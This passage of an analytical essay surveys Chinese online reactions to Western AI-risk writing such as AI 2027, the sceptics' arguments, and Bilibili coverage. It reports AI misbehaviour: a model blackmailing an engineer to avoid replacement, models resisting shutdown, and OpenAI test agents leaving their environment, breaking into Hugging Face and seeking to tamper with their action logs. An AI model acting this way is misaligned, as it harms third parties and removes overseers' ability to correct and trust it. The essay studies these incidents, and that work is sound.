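Kokotajlo's record led Arima Kana to take the forecast more seriously, though not uncritically. Arima Kana was one of the few who judged him by his accuracy rather than his nationality or former employer. That record consists mainly of "What 2026 Looks Like", which he wrote before ChatGPT existed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't check the date could take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. This is a friendly assessment,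 because the blog's owner, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Even so, a dated public document is better evidence than most people in the debate can offer.

### Anger about China's role

Many of those who answered objected to how the scenario portrayed China. One user claimed that 28% of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants and asked, "why do former OpenAI people hate China?" Hu criticised the scenario's treatment of semiconductor controls. A few users went further and urged the Chinese government to "reunite with Taiwan" or take a harder line with the United States.

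The complaint about the portrayal is understandable but incomplete, because a reader could take the scenario as an insult to the American and Chinese governments alike. An American company builds the AI that kills nearly everyone, and its managers choose to continue after seeing signs of trouble. China's AI also betrays its makers, in secret negotiations with the American one.

The thread was unusually frank. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays, including *AI 2027* and Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". Only 43% of the sources mentioned US-China competition, and most of those did so in passing, although all four essays are largely about it.

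Duff's study also gives reason not to treat the thread's hostility as typical. He classified 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay. He describes the overall pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", but a neutral summary is not evidence of sympathy. Most of his sources were also articles rather than posts by ordinary users. But he did find clear alarm on Zhihu, where one user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front has already gone over a cliff.

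### Can a program that predicts text want anything?

People who doubt the danger often make the technical objection that language models have no goals of their own. Few dated posts by ordinary users argue this in detail. The clearest Chinese version comes from a Sina blogger, who wrote that the models continue a text by probability.

The simplest objection is that a text predictor cannot pursue anything. The Hugging Face incident, the subject of Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026), contradicts this. Whatever happened inside OpenAI's models, they selected a target because it would help with a task.

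A better version of the objection is that the goal came from OpenAI. The models pursued a good test result because they had been set the test, and nothing in the incident shows that they would have pursued a plan of their own for years. That is true, and it leaves the alarmed camp's claim about lasting goals unproven. But an agent without lasting goals can still harm people by breaking into their computers during a task that takes an afternoon.

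The blogger Sleepy raises a related doubt about laboratory evidence in *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety?"), which the business site Huxiu republished on 15 September 2026. In an Anthropic experiment, a model resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. Sleepy points out three things that headlines and short videos omitted: the researchers had closed off every legitimate way for the model to achieve its aim, the rate was zero under normal conditions, and nobody had observed such blackmail in real use.

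Sleepy is right to complain about the headlines, because the 96% is not the chance that a chatbot will blackmail its user. But the test result still matters, just as engineers who test a bridge with loads heavier than normal traffic don't ignore a crack because no lorry has yet caused one. By September, the absence of blackmail in real use was also less reassuring than it sounds, because AI agents had already done a different kind of harm to Hugging Face during a test that the company was not part of.

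### Is the industry on the wrong path?

Other sceptics doubt that language models will ever become AGI. Wang Peng, a senior expert at Tencent Research Institute, makes this case at length in a 2026 essay, which Qian translates in *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start*. Qian links to the Chinese original without naming the site that first published it, and Wang works for a research arm of one of China's largest technology companies. The essay is therefore evidence of an industry insider's views rather than those of ordinary Zhihu or Weibo users.

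Wang argues that the industry chose large language models because OpenAI told investors a persuasive story, and that competitors then had to follow or lose money and staff. His main authority is Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whom he credits with listing four weaknesses of present systems:

- They cannot plan far ahead.
- They stop learning once training ends.
- They can solve problems but cannot pose interesting new ones.
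- Their abilities are so uneven that nobody can predict where they will fail.

Wang concludes that the industry is on the wrong path. But he also reports that Hassabis expects AGI in five to eight years. If Hassabis is right, the weaknesses delay the danger by a few years but don't remove it. Wang's strongest sentence about the path also paraphrases Hassabis, who said only that the crucial abilities "may not be" on it.

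None of the four weaknesses prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The models didn't need to learn anything permanently or ask a profound question to find a vulnerability. The last weakness is arguably a reason for more concern, because an operator who cannot predict where a system will fail will find it hard to decide how much freedom to give it.

In the spring of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, independently tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had said was too dangerous for general release. The model solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a computer to find a hidden piece of text. According to a Xinhua report carried by the China Review News Agency, it was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network from beginning to end. However, the simulated company had no staff or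 tools defending it, and the model failed a test that involved disrupting the software that controls infrastructure. These results count against both the claim that such systems only produce plausible text and the claim that they can break into anything.

### Will the electricity run out?

Wang's other technical argument is about energy, which the blogger Liu Wei had also raised against *AI 2027*. Wang writes that the computing power used to train the most advanced models has doubled every three to four months over the past decade, while electricity supply grows by a roughly constant amount each year. A quantity that keeps doubling eventually overtakes one that grows by a constant amount.

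Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years. At that rate, if chips never became more efficient, a data centre that uses 100 megawatts today would need about 51,000 megawatts in three years. That is most of the capacity of the hydropower project on the lower Yarlung Tsangpo river in Tibet, which Wang puts at about 60,000 megawatts. China will not complete that project until 2033.

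So growth at that rate cannot continue for long. The rate may be out of date, since it resembles an estimate that OpenAI published in 2018 for the preceding six years, but slower doubling would only postpone the problem. This is a strong argument against any forecast that simply extends the curve.

It is a weaker argument against danger, because Wang doesn't show that growth will stop before AI can do great harm. He also reports that the price of running a model, per unit of text, fell a thousandfold in three years. He uses this to show that cheaper AI gets used so much more that total consumption rises. But the lower price also means that once somebody has built a dangerous system, many more people will soon be able to afford to run it.

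### Could the state cut the power?

A Chinese version of the off-switch argument relies on the state to shut down a dangerous AI. According to the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika's summary of a September 2026 *New York Times* article about Chinese attitudes to AI catastrophe, the answer to an escaped agent may be as simple as cutting off the internet, blacking out the area and punishing whoever let it out. One person the newspaper interviewed said that the authorities could switch off a whole city's electricity in an instant, and asked how anyone could convince the Communist Party that something living in a computer was a threat.

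These are experts' views, and evidence that ordinary users share them is lacking. The argument is an answer to Hinton's claim that AI will talk people out of using the switch, because an official can order a blackout without talking to the AI. The argument is strongest if the authorities notice the problem early, know which machines to turn off and control the place where those machines are. They could not have blacked out OpenAI's data centres in July. A blackout would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps, so an official might hesitate to order one if the agent had so far only stolen some passwords.

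In the same article, Fang Liang, who heads AI safety work at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, attributes Chinese calm about AI to culture. She contrasts the Western story of Frankenstein's monster with a Chinese tradition in which humans and everything else, including AI, belong to nature. This may describe some people's attitudes, but it fits poorly with the Zhihu users of the 2010s, many of whom worried about the future of humanity and took their examples from *The Matrix*.

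### Who profits from fear?

The dismissive camp grew louder in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. By the time 爱范儿's *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026) appeared, his post on X had drawn more than 170 million views, more than OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-6 Astra model. Amodei then called for the industry to slow down. Chinese technology media responded with exposés of the money behind the warnings.

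The headline by 梦瑶 (2026), in *A社“AI末日”资本黑手被揪出，炒作焦虑为IPO圈钱！难怪仇视DeepSeek开源*, contains most of the charges. It accuses A社 ("Company A", a nickname for Anthropic) of stirring up anxiety to make money from its planned sale of shares to the public, and adds that no wonder it hates DeepSeek's open models. Much of the article relays two Americans. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the housing market before the 2008 crash, gave four reasons for distrust:

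1. Present models are not dangerous enough to justify a slowdown.
2. An industry-wide slowdown would suit the companies already in front.
3. A company about to sell shares needs publicity, and "so powerful it might be dangerous" is publicity.
4. If progress stalls, the companies can tell investors that they slowed down for humanity's sake.

Only the first argument is about whether AI is dangerous. The others are about motives, and the last two are hard to disprove when combined, because doubters could treat rapid progress as publicity and slow progress as an excuse.

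The other American, the blogger Kevin Bass, traced links between Anthropic's early investors, charities, safety researchers, organisations that test models and media projects about AI safety. He called the network the "AI Doom Machine". If his account of the funding is accurate, readers have good reason to ask for evidence from outside the network. Such evidence includes the British test of Claude Mythos Preview and confirmation of the July attack by its victim, Hugging Face, which would have had to cooperate if the attack was a publicity stunt.

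*AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (于雷, 2026) summarises a discussion among editors at the American site TechCrunch that treats the same suspicion more carefully. Kirsten Korosec thought the warnings might be a form of showing off, even if unintentional, because a weak model would frighten no one. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents didn't look like polished publicity and suggested that the companies did not fully understand their own models. Anthony Ha thought Coxon deserved more credit than a worried executive because Coxon had given up his job.

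Companies usually hide their products' defects from investors, but Korosec argued that an AI company could gain by advertising them, because the AI market may reward danger as a sign of technical leadership. That is plausible, and Altman accused Anthropic of much the same thing in April. According to the Xinhua report, he compared the company to someone who announces a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. By September he was publicly calling for a slowdown himself. A reader who judges claims by motive would have to discount both statements, the first because Altman was criticising a competitor and the second because his company would benefit from the rules.

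Payment raises the same difficulty, because both sides have paid to spread their message, so payment alone can't show which side is wrong. Sleepy describes a lobbying firm that offered the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder money to tell her viewers, from a prewritten script, that AI would destroy humanity. She refused. According to Sleepy, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that warns about AI, spent $8 million on advertising in key states, while an opposing group, Build American AI, paid creators $5,000 for each optimistic post.

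爱范儿 argues instead that anxiety is pointless because the result is the same whether or not the warnings are true. If they are true, AI will replace everybody's job, from the lowest-paid worker's to the chief executive's, and if they are false, the bubble will burst and the jobs and investments that depend on AI will disappear. But a market crash is not the same result as the permanent replacement of human labour, and the argument omits extinction, which is different from both. People can also still influence which of these outcomes happens.

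### Would regulation protect the public or the companies?

A more specific version of the charge is that AI companies spread fear to obtain rules that favour them. *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026), 凤凰网科技's summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, cites Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia University's engineering school, who says public fear gives Anthropic leverage to push for regulation that benefits it. The main dispute is about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many of the best are Chinese, and they are much cheaper than Anthropic's.

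Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good. This still allows restrictions on models that do have them, and critics will ask who decides which models are dangerous. Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto defended the worry about open models, saying that users immediately remove the safeguards from any open model and that nobody can take it back after its release.

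Bryan's argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's sincerity, so pointing to the company's revenue doesn't answer it. A better answer is that open models also help defenders. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 in July because anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Hu Yiming's warning on Zhihu against developing AGI behind closed doors looks stronger after that episode than it did in April 2025. But one case isn't enough to tell whether open models help defenders more than attackers, and the balance may change as the models improve.

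### Are the warnings aimed at China?

Users who consider the warnings anti-Chinese can point to Amodei's September essay. According to AP's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), he called for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities as part of a wider argument for a global slowdown. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" for the United States.

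The Chinese authorities quickly objected to the American executives' proposals. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the state newspaper China Daily called them a "coordinated play", and the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. Users who wrote similar things that week may have been repeating the official line or expressing their own opinion. But Zhihu users had already accused American forecasters of anti-China bias in April 2025, so the suspicion predates the editorials.

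In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) found that commenters on Zhihu and the lifestyle platform Xiaohongshu described Amodei's talk of major risks as tired alarmism. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human". They were responding to a blog post in praise of DeepSeek, which would naturally attract people who agreed with it. Zhang thinks many Chinese observers look for a hidden plan behind a sincere belief. Amodei holds that AI will greatly increase national power and that democracies should therefore lead. When Zhang explained this to a Chinese acquaintance, the acquaintance could hardly believe there was nothing more to it.

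If she is right, the users who see Amodei as hostile are correct, but those who infer that he doesn't believe in the danger are wrong. His two positions are still in tension, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, it should matter little whether an American or a Chinese company builds the first one. He could reply that a country with a secure lead can risk slowing down, unlike one that is behind. But a Chinese user may accept the danger and still see no reason why the United States should have the lead.

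### Are the owners the real danger?

The commenters were praising a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published on WeChat on 13 September 2026. He expects AI to lead towards one of two extremes. One is communism, in which machines raise everyone's standard of living. The other resembles *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city that corporations control. A few companies would own most resources, and a tiny minority would have the best AI while everyone else had a feeble version.

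Liu takes AI's abilities seriously. He writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip, and he thinks AI will probably write them as well as he does within six months to a year. He keeps working because other companies would make him redundant anyway if he stopped. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too", he writes. The alarmed camp gives a similar explanation for why nobody slows down.

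His remedy is to give everyone the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. He doesn't trust OpenAI to do this and trusts Anthropic even less, comparing Anthropic's control of AGI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang reports that the comments on Zhihu, on Xiaohongshu and under the post itself were overwhelmingly supportive.

The comparison is offensive, and it undermines his remedy, because people who were relieved that Hitler never had the bomb did not conclude that everyone should have one. Liu's case is stronger for AI that is useful and not very dangerous, where wide access would stop a few companies from charging whatever they liked. Even then, somebody with a million chips can do more with a free model than somebody with a laptop. Liu also works for a company that gives its models away, so a user who dismisses Anthropic's warnings because of its business interests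 should be equally suspicious of his argument.

His fear of concentrated power is compatible with a fear of losing control. In the better ending of *AI 2027*, a small group of people commands a superintelligence that works as intended, and for Liu that might be the bad ending. Open access would not help if the system had goals that nobody intended, because everyone would have a copy of the same dangerous machine. Even perfect alignment would not help people whom the owner chose to ignore. 贺 argues that the central question is who has the right to decide what AI is used for, but that question is central only as long as somebody is able to decide.

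Wang expects AI wealth to form a steep pyramid, with a few model and chip companies at the top and many displaced people at the bottom living on a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone. He suspects that the payment would mainly keep them from revolting, and he doubts that governments could collect the money for it, because AI companies could threaten to move abroad. He also cites a trial backed by Altman that gave a thousand low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. The payments improved their well-being for a while, but they worked fewer hours and ended up without significantly higher savings.

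Wang concedes that the trial didn't imitate mass unemployment, so it is weak evidence about a world with hardly any jobs to go back to. He also argues that language models will probably never become AGI, yet he bases his gravest warning about work on an AGI that replaces people's ability to learn new skills. He could plausibly reply that much weaker systems are enough to ruin translators and call-centre workers, but in that case the displaced could still retrain, and the outlook is less bleak than he suggests.

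It is unclear how many users share these worries about work. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* estimates that 72% of Chinese workers have jobs that depend on physical presence or manual skill, compared with 47% in the United States, so most have less immediate reason to fear a chatbot. Young people starting office careers are more exposed, and they are well represented on Zhihu and Bilibili. In 2025 the People's Daily reported that young people's second-biggest concern, after the cost of housing and living, was "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". Because that category combines the shortage of good jobs with AI, many of those who chose it may have been thinking little about AI.

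## What does Bilibili explain and translate about AI risk?

Bilibili users upload subtitled Western interviews about AI, narrated summaries of Western forecasts, and interviews of their own. No Bilibili video about AI danger with a published view count reached a large audience. The two with the fullest records, both about *AI 2027*, had 949 views in total when researchers noted the figures in spring 2025. The Zhihu thread about the same scenario had more than 160 times as many views.

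Two videos are weak evidence about Bilibili as a whole. Published figures are lacking for the videos most likely to have done better, such as Chinese versions of explainers by the British alignment YouTuber Robert Miles or the German animation studio Kurzgesagt. They are also lacking for talks by Hinton and Yudkowsky, explainers about AGI from the big Chinese science channels, and videos about the AI incidents of 2026. Bilibili shows each video's view count, so a few hours of searching the site would probably settle whether any of these was a hit.

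### A student interviews two researchers

The oldest dated example is the Tsinghua student's 2020 vlog about AI ethics. Mao and Shi-Kupfer give its title, which means roughly "Deepfakes? Romance between people and machines? Are you ready for the age of AI?" A student might come across faked videos and artificial lovers in ordinary life, and neither requires a superintelligence. If the title is a fair guide, the vlog was more about everyday life with AI than about whether humans would survive it.

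The two Megvii researchers presumably knew a lot about face recognition, but they also had reason to protect their employer. It is unclear whether the student asked about the school surveillance system that had angered Weibo users in 2018.

Mao and Shi-Kupfer call the vlog popular but give no view count. The writer who praised it on WeChat under the name Alter thought "perfect rules for AI governance" were within reach now that young people had begun to discuss the subject. Mao and Shi-Kupfer consider this too optimistic, and one interview with two engineers is weak evidence for it. But some of Alter's many readers probably heard about the vlog's subject without opening Bilibili, and a view count would not include them.

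### How Western videos reach Bilibili

YouTube is blocked in mainland China, so Western videos usually reach viewers there through reposts. According to Fortune (2024), Chinese fans of the American YouTuber MrBeast opened a Bilibili account for him in 2023 and reposted some of his videos until his own team took over the account. Fans choose videos based on what they like, have time to subtitle and think the platform will accept.

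Other translators ask for permission first. Wu's *Bilibili Media Operation* describes a group of students who subtitled StatQuest, a channel that explains statistics and machine learning, because their classmates were struggling with a course. By Wu's undated count, the group had translated more than 30 videos and gained over 38,000 followers and nearly 500,000 views. That is probably under 17,000 views per video, but still about 20 times as many as the more popular of the two *AI 2027* videos had. Hanyu Alice Zhang's *Sharing STEM YouTube Content with China Through the Bilibili Video Platform* describes a team that translates the physics channel Veritasium and later took on two more science and mathematics channels. She reports that the later two grew rapidly on Bilibili but gives no figures.

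Bilibili has capable translators and viewers who will sit through difficult material, but none of these channels is mainly about AI danger. A student preparing for an exam has more reason to watch StatQuest than a talk about losing control of superintelligence. The organisers of what they called China's first lecture series on alignment did translate some alignment texts to advertise it, and they invited Western researchers, including Paul Christiano and Max Tegmark. It is unclear how many ordinary viewers the lectures reached.

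Chinese readers can check a summary of a written forecast against the original more easily than viewers can check a subtitled interview. The *AI 2027* website opens in mainland China without a VPN, and Duff found that the three other Western essays he studied also appeared to be freely accessible. To check whether an interview's subtitles leave something out, viewers need a VPN or a transcript.

### An *AI 2027* walkthrough without the worst ending

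The uploader 7okis, who also makes videos about programming, software tools and games, posted a narrated walkthrough of *AI 2027* on 5 April 2025, within two days of the scenario's publication. The video mostly translates and summarises the scenario, with little personal opinion. It had 105 views, five likes, six favourites and one comment when researchers recorded the figures.

The walkthrough kept most of the early scenes involving China, which 新智元 had removed from its article, but skipped details of the protests in the ending where the American company slows down. In that ending, protests spread across China around 2030, China's own AI sabotages the government's attempts to suppress them, and the government falls. A Chinese uploader would know to leave this out without being told, and caution is a more likely explanation than lack of time because the video covered the rest of the ending.

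7okis also left out the ending in which nearly everyone dies and told viewers to look it up themselves. Political caution explains this less well, because human extinction doesn't embarrass any particular government. 7okis may have thought the video was long enough. But this omission changes the message more than the missing protests do, because viewers see people catch a deceptive AI in time and never see what happens if they fail.

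Liu Wei's blog post did the opposite, covering the race ending and omitting the slowdown. Someone who had watched 7okis and someone who had read Liu could have argued about whether *AI 2027* was too pessimistic without realising that they knew different endings.

7okis did give viewers some idea of the missing danger by comparing the scenario to Philip K. Dick's stories and to *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game. The player is an AI whose task is to make paperclips, and it ends up turning the whole universe into them. The AI has no malice and does exactly what its goal requires. The game's story is a better explanation of misalignment than those in many serious summaries, so comparing the danger to fiction doesn't always make it seem less real.

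The video's title also suggests a game. It calls the scenario a 争霸 (zhēngbà), or struggle for supremacy, the word that ends the Chinese titles of the strategy games *StarCraft* and *Warcraft*. Some people scrolling past may have taken the video for entertainment. At the end, 7okis asks viewers whether the story makes them shudder or just seems bizarre.

### A three-hour interview that stops after 46 minutes

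Early on 6 April 2025, an account called AI深度研究员 ("AI deep researcher") posted part of the American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, with Chinese subtitles. It had 844 views, 13 likes, 34 favourites, two shares and no comments when researchers recorded these figures. Bilibili users add a video to their favourites to save it, so some of the 34 people who did so may have meant to watch it later.

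The original lasts about three hours. The Bilibili version contains its first four sections, which introduce *AI 2027* and cover forecasts for 2025 and 2026, why language models had not made scientific discoveries, and whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development. It omits later sections, including those on the race with China, government control of AI companies, misalignment, and whether superintelligence could transform science. The account had not uploaded any of these later sections separately.

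The researchers who recorded the video thought the cut suggested that its editors preferred to avoid questions of control, ethics and global power. That is possible, since other Chinese writers left the rivalry with the United States out of their accounts of *AI 2027*.

A simpler explanation is that the uploader translated the beginning and stopped. The four sections are consecutive, and the first missing topic is science, which is politically harmless, so an uploader who wanted only to avoid China could have kept it. Misalignment was not a forbidden subject either, since Zhihu users were discussing alignment openly that same week. Subtitling three hours of conversation is a lot of work, and the uploader had little encouragement to continue because the video had no comments.

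The uploader may still have been cautious, since they could have seen the list of sections and stopped well before the awkward ones. The account's other videos would help to decide between the explanations. If it usually posts only the opening of long interviews, politics isn't needed to explain this one.

In either case, viewers heard that AI might soon do much of the work of improving AI, but not the section on why the resulting AI might turn against people. The Chinese title, "Predicting AI development in 2027", doesn't suggest any danger either.

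### What a deliberate cut looks like

The written translations in Duff's study contain clearer cases of deliberate editing. The financial news service 华尔街见闻 published a nearly complete Chinese version of Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Running out of time wouldn't explain the loss of one paragraph from the middle of an essay. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities". The omission of the protests from 7okis's video resembles these edits, but the interview that stops after 46 minutes doesn't.

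Duff thinks most such omissions were decisions by individual writers or editors, though he adds that they may also reflect that readers are more interested in technology than in geopolitics. He found that 60% of the sources on *AI 2027* mentioned competition between the United States and China, compared with 18% of those on Amodei's essay. This may be partly because the rivalry drives the plot of *AI 2027*, so a writer who removes it has to find another reason for the characters to rush, whereas Amodei's essay still makes sense without a few passages about China.

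These written edits mostly kept criticism of China from readers and left the warning about AI intact. The two Bilibili videos lost part of that warning, probably by accident.

### How large is a large audience on Bilibili?

In August 2026, a 26-minute animated film on Bilibili passed 14.5 million views and topped the site's overall ranking, according to Global Times' *AI-generated Chinese short film goes viral by turning monsters into a story*. Qingguadan made it with several AI tools, including a video generator from ByteDance. In the film, a historian finds that supposed monsters are people suffering from famine and forced labour, and records them as monsters to protect them. Viewers first discussed the AI-generated images and then increasingly the story, which is not about AI danger.

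A film about superintelligence can attract a similar audience elsewhere. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours reports that its YouTube film *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, based on *AI 2027*, passed 10 million views.

| Video | Date | Views | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua student's vlog | 2020 | "Popular", no count | AI ethics |
| 7okis's walkthrough | 5 April 2025 | 105 | *AI 2027* |
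| Subtitled Patel interview | 6 April 2025 | 844 | *AI 2027* |
| StatQuest in Chinese | Undated count | Nearly 500,000 for over 30 videos | Machine learning for students |
| Qingguadan's film | August 2026 | Over 14.5 million | Historical fantasy made with AI |
| *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, on YouTube | Undated count | Over 10 million | *AI 2027* |

The comparison with YouTube is partly unfair, because 80,000 Hours has a professional video team and the Bilibili uploaders made their versions within three days. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that *AI 2027* was simply a poor subject for video. Chinese readers were also interested in it. Duff estimates that Chinese coverage of the scenario had more than a million views in total, and that most of his sources had between 1,000 and 100,000. Both Bilibili videos had fewer than 1,000. Their low counts probably have more to do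 with who uploaded them, and how, than with a lack of interest in AI danger among Bilibili's users.

### What do bullet comments add?

According to 虎嗅's *B站盈利的代价* (2026) ("The price of Bilibili's profits"), bullet comments, ordinary comments and fan remixes bring users back to Bilibili for series they could watch elsewhere.

Each bullet comment is attached to a specific moment in the video, so a researcher could see which sentence in a talk made viewers laugh or object. Ordinary comment sections seldom show this. If viewers typed "science fiction" when Kokotajlo gave a date but not when he described how AI could speed up research, that would suggest they doubted the timeline more than the mechanism.

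The comments are much less useful for counting opinions. *bilibili弹幕发展与实践* (谭, 2019), a presentation about how Bilibili uses on-screen comments, traces their name, 弹幕, to the dense hail of bullets in shooting games. In Japan, where the format began, people used the term only when a mass of identical comments filled the screen. Viewers still copy one another this way, so a hundred copies of "humanity is finished" could come from people who are frightened or from people who enjoy joining in.

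In the summer of 2026, 浙江宣传 reports, viewers of a Chinese period drama filled the screen with bullet comments such as "AI感太重" ("it looks too much like AI") and "生理性厌恶" ("physical revulsion") during its AI-generated opening titles. The producers replaced the titles with live-action ones within three days. The drama may not have been on Bilibili, since other Chinese video sites also have bullet comments, but the incident shows that such comments can have an effect.

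These viewers were complaining about ugly pictures. The commentary went on to treat the titles and the Hugging Face break-in as two signs that people were failing to keep AI in its proper role, but the comments it quotes don't connect the two. A count of hostile bullet comments containing "AI" would mix disgust at bad images with fear of a machine nobody can stop. The emotion scores that place Bilibili above Weibo don't isolate that fear either, because they measure responses to AI products, not to warnings. The two *AI 2027* videos offer too little evidence to measure it, since they had one ordinary comment between them and nobody has published a count of their bullet comments.

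## How did users react when AI systems misbehaved?

Chinese newspapers, officials and security experts commented at length on the AI incidents of 2026, but ordinary users' comments are much harder to find. The few that reporters have quoted are mostly about OpenClaw, an AI agent that many people installed early in the year, and concern money and work more than danger. The best record of the reaction on Weibo to the Hugging Face incident in July is a handful of hashtags, which newspapers and state-led accounts promoted.

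### Blackmail tests and robot videos

In 2025 Anthropic reported that in a simulated test, its model Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose an engineer's private life to avoid being replaced. Other researchers reported tests in which models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Videos of humanoid robots lurching at people or thrashing about also spread online.

It is unclear how Weibo users reacted to any of these. Reactions to the robot videos might be more informative, because viewers could judge the footage for themselves, whereas anyone discussing the tests had to rely on a laboratory's account. But a robot that loses its balance and hits somebody has malfunctioned, and people can be frightened of it without thinking it was resisting anyone. A count that combined reactions to both kinds of story would therefore be a poor measure of fear of losing control.

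### Raising lobsters

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. It connects a language model to a user's computer so the model can answer emails, manage a calendar or book a hotel. After Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and others released their own versions. In early March, crowds gathered outside Tencent's and Baidu's headquarters, where the companies were helping people install OpenClaw.

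According to Global Voices, fans on Chinese social media claimed that an OpenClaw agent, or "lobster", could edit videos, mark students' work and trade shares around the clock. Some influencers predicted that agents would replace ordinary apps and urged their followers to join in before it was too late. Shops in some cities ran out of Mac Minis, the small computers people bought to run their lobsters, and people bought tens of thousands of OpenClaw textbooks in a month.

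Many people lost their enthusiasm within weeks. In a Weibo post about the fear of falling behind, the blogger Yuan Guoxing mocked the idea that a lobster was an employee who worked 24 hours a day. In his experience, owners spent a great deal of time adjusting a lobster that could do nothing, then had to work desperately hard to pay for it. He thought this might be the most ironic thing of 2026. By his figures, a rented server and a cheap Chinese model together cost between 80 and 280 yuan a month, which was barely enough to keep the lobster running, and a top foreign model could cost more than 10,000 yuan a month.

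Another popular Weibo user, Fan Deng, wrote, 养龙虾，不如先养好自己 ("Instead of raising a lobster, take care of yourself first"). Some anxious beginners reportedly paid for help installing the agent and then paid again to have it removed.

Yuan complained that his lobster did too little, and neither blogger's complaint was about a machine that might escape. Yuan wrote about the fear of losing one's place in the economy, and Global Voices reports that even state-funded media thought the marketing had made this fear worse. Dismissive users accuse American companies of selling AI by frightening people about how powerful it is. In the spring of 2026, Chinese companies and influencers also used fear to sell AI, by making people afraid of what would happen if they didn't use it.

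The authorities' security warnings were about a minor loss of control, in which an agent obeys a stranger instead of its owner. Switching to Chinese versions may have helped if those had stricter settings. But the users who switched seem to have chosen based on which company they trusted, and probably few of them could test how either version behaved.

Global Voices gives no view counts for these posts, and both writers had a following, so their reactions may not be typical. But they are among the few reactions with known dates from people discussing an AI agent that they or their readers might have tried.

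### How the Hugging Face story reached Weibo

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well about 1,200 agents could exploit software flaws, and agents from this group left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. No human had told them to attack it.

ChinaTalk's account of the Chinese reaction quotes newspapers, a security think tank, a government researcher and the security entrepreneur Zhou Hongyi, but no ordinary users. Its closest evidence about them is that state-led channels on Weibo amplified a hashtag that translates as "Hugging Face sought help from a Chinese model", alongside the one about OpenAI losing control.

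On 20 July, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, but didn't yet know whose AI had attacked it. OpenAI admitted responsibility the next day. So Chinese readers could briefly be proud of GLM-5.2 without an American culprit to compare it with.

On the evening of 22 July the business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 posted the news on Weibo with three hashtags:

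- #OpenAI模型失控# ("OpenAI model loses control")
- #OpenAI回应AI失控发起网络攻击# ("OpenAI responds to out-of-control AI launching a cyberattack")
- #OpenAI模型测试失控侵入抱抱脸系统# ("OpenAI model loses control in test and breaks into Hugging Face's systems")

The newspaper announced in its post, with an exclamation mark, that AI had broken through human limits and launched a cyberattack by itself. Only the third hashtag mentions a test. A user who saw only the first hashtag in a list of topics would not have learned that the agents were taking a test or what they had done.

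The first hashtag is probably the one ChinaTalk translates as "OpenAI lost control of its model". If so, the English is more accusatory than the Chinese, which makes the model the subject and explicitly blames nobody. ChinaTalk used Anthropic's Claude for most of its translations and then adjusted the wording, so a single English verb may not closely match the original.

The published accounts don't give view counts for these hashtags. Even with those counts, it would be hard to tell how many people agreed with the newspaper's version of the news and how many had only read it. Chinese commentators interpreted the incident in at least four ways, and anyone who already distrusted the industry could also have seen it as publicity.

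### Was it a real warning?

Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), the newspaper of China's science ministry, reported on 29 August that OpenAI had called the incident a warning to itself and the world. Its report relied heavily on investigations that OpenAI and two American research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published three days earlier. The newspaper asked how people could detect such behaviour in time and prevent agents from working together in ways that increase the risk.

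Some details in the investigations matter more to the alarmed camp's argument than the break-in does. None of the agents alerted a human, and at least a fifth, according to METR, were interested in tampering with the records of their actions. People can correct an AI system only if they know how it has behaved, so an agent that alters its own records undermines one of the main safeguards. The investigators also published their reports in Chinese, so Zhihu and Weibo users could check the details without relying on a newspaper, though it is unclear how many did.

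Zhou Hongyi was most concerned about AI agents' persistence. In a commentary he shared on social media in July, he wrote that an agent doesn't have to be brilliant at every step, because it never gets tired. A human hacker may give up after several hundred failures, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and still get in on the last attempt.

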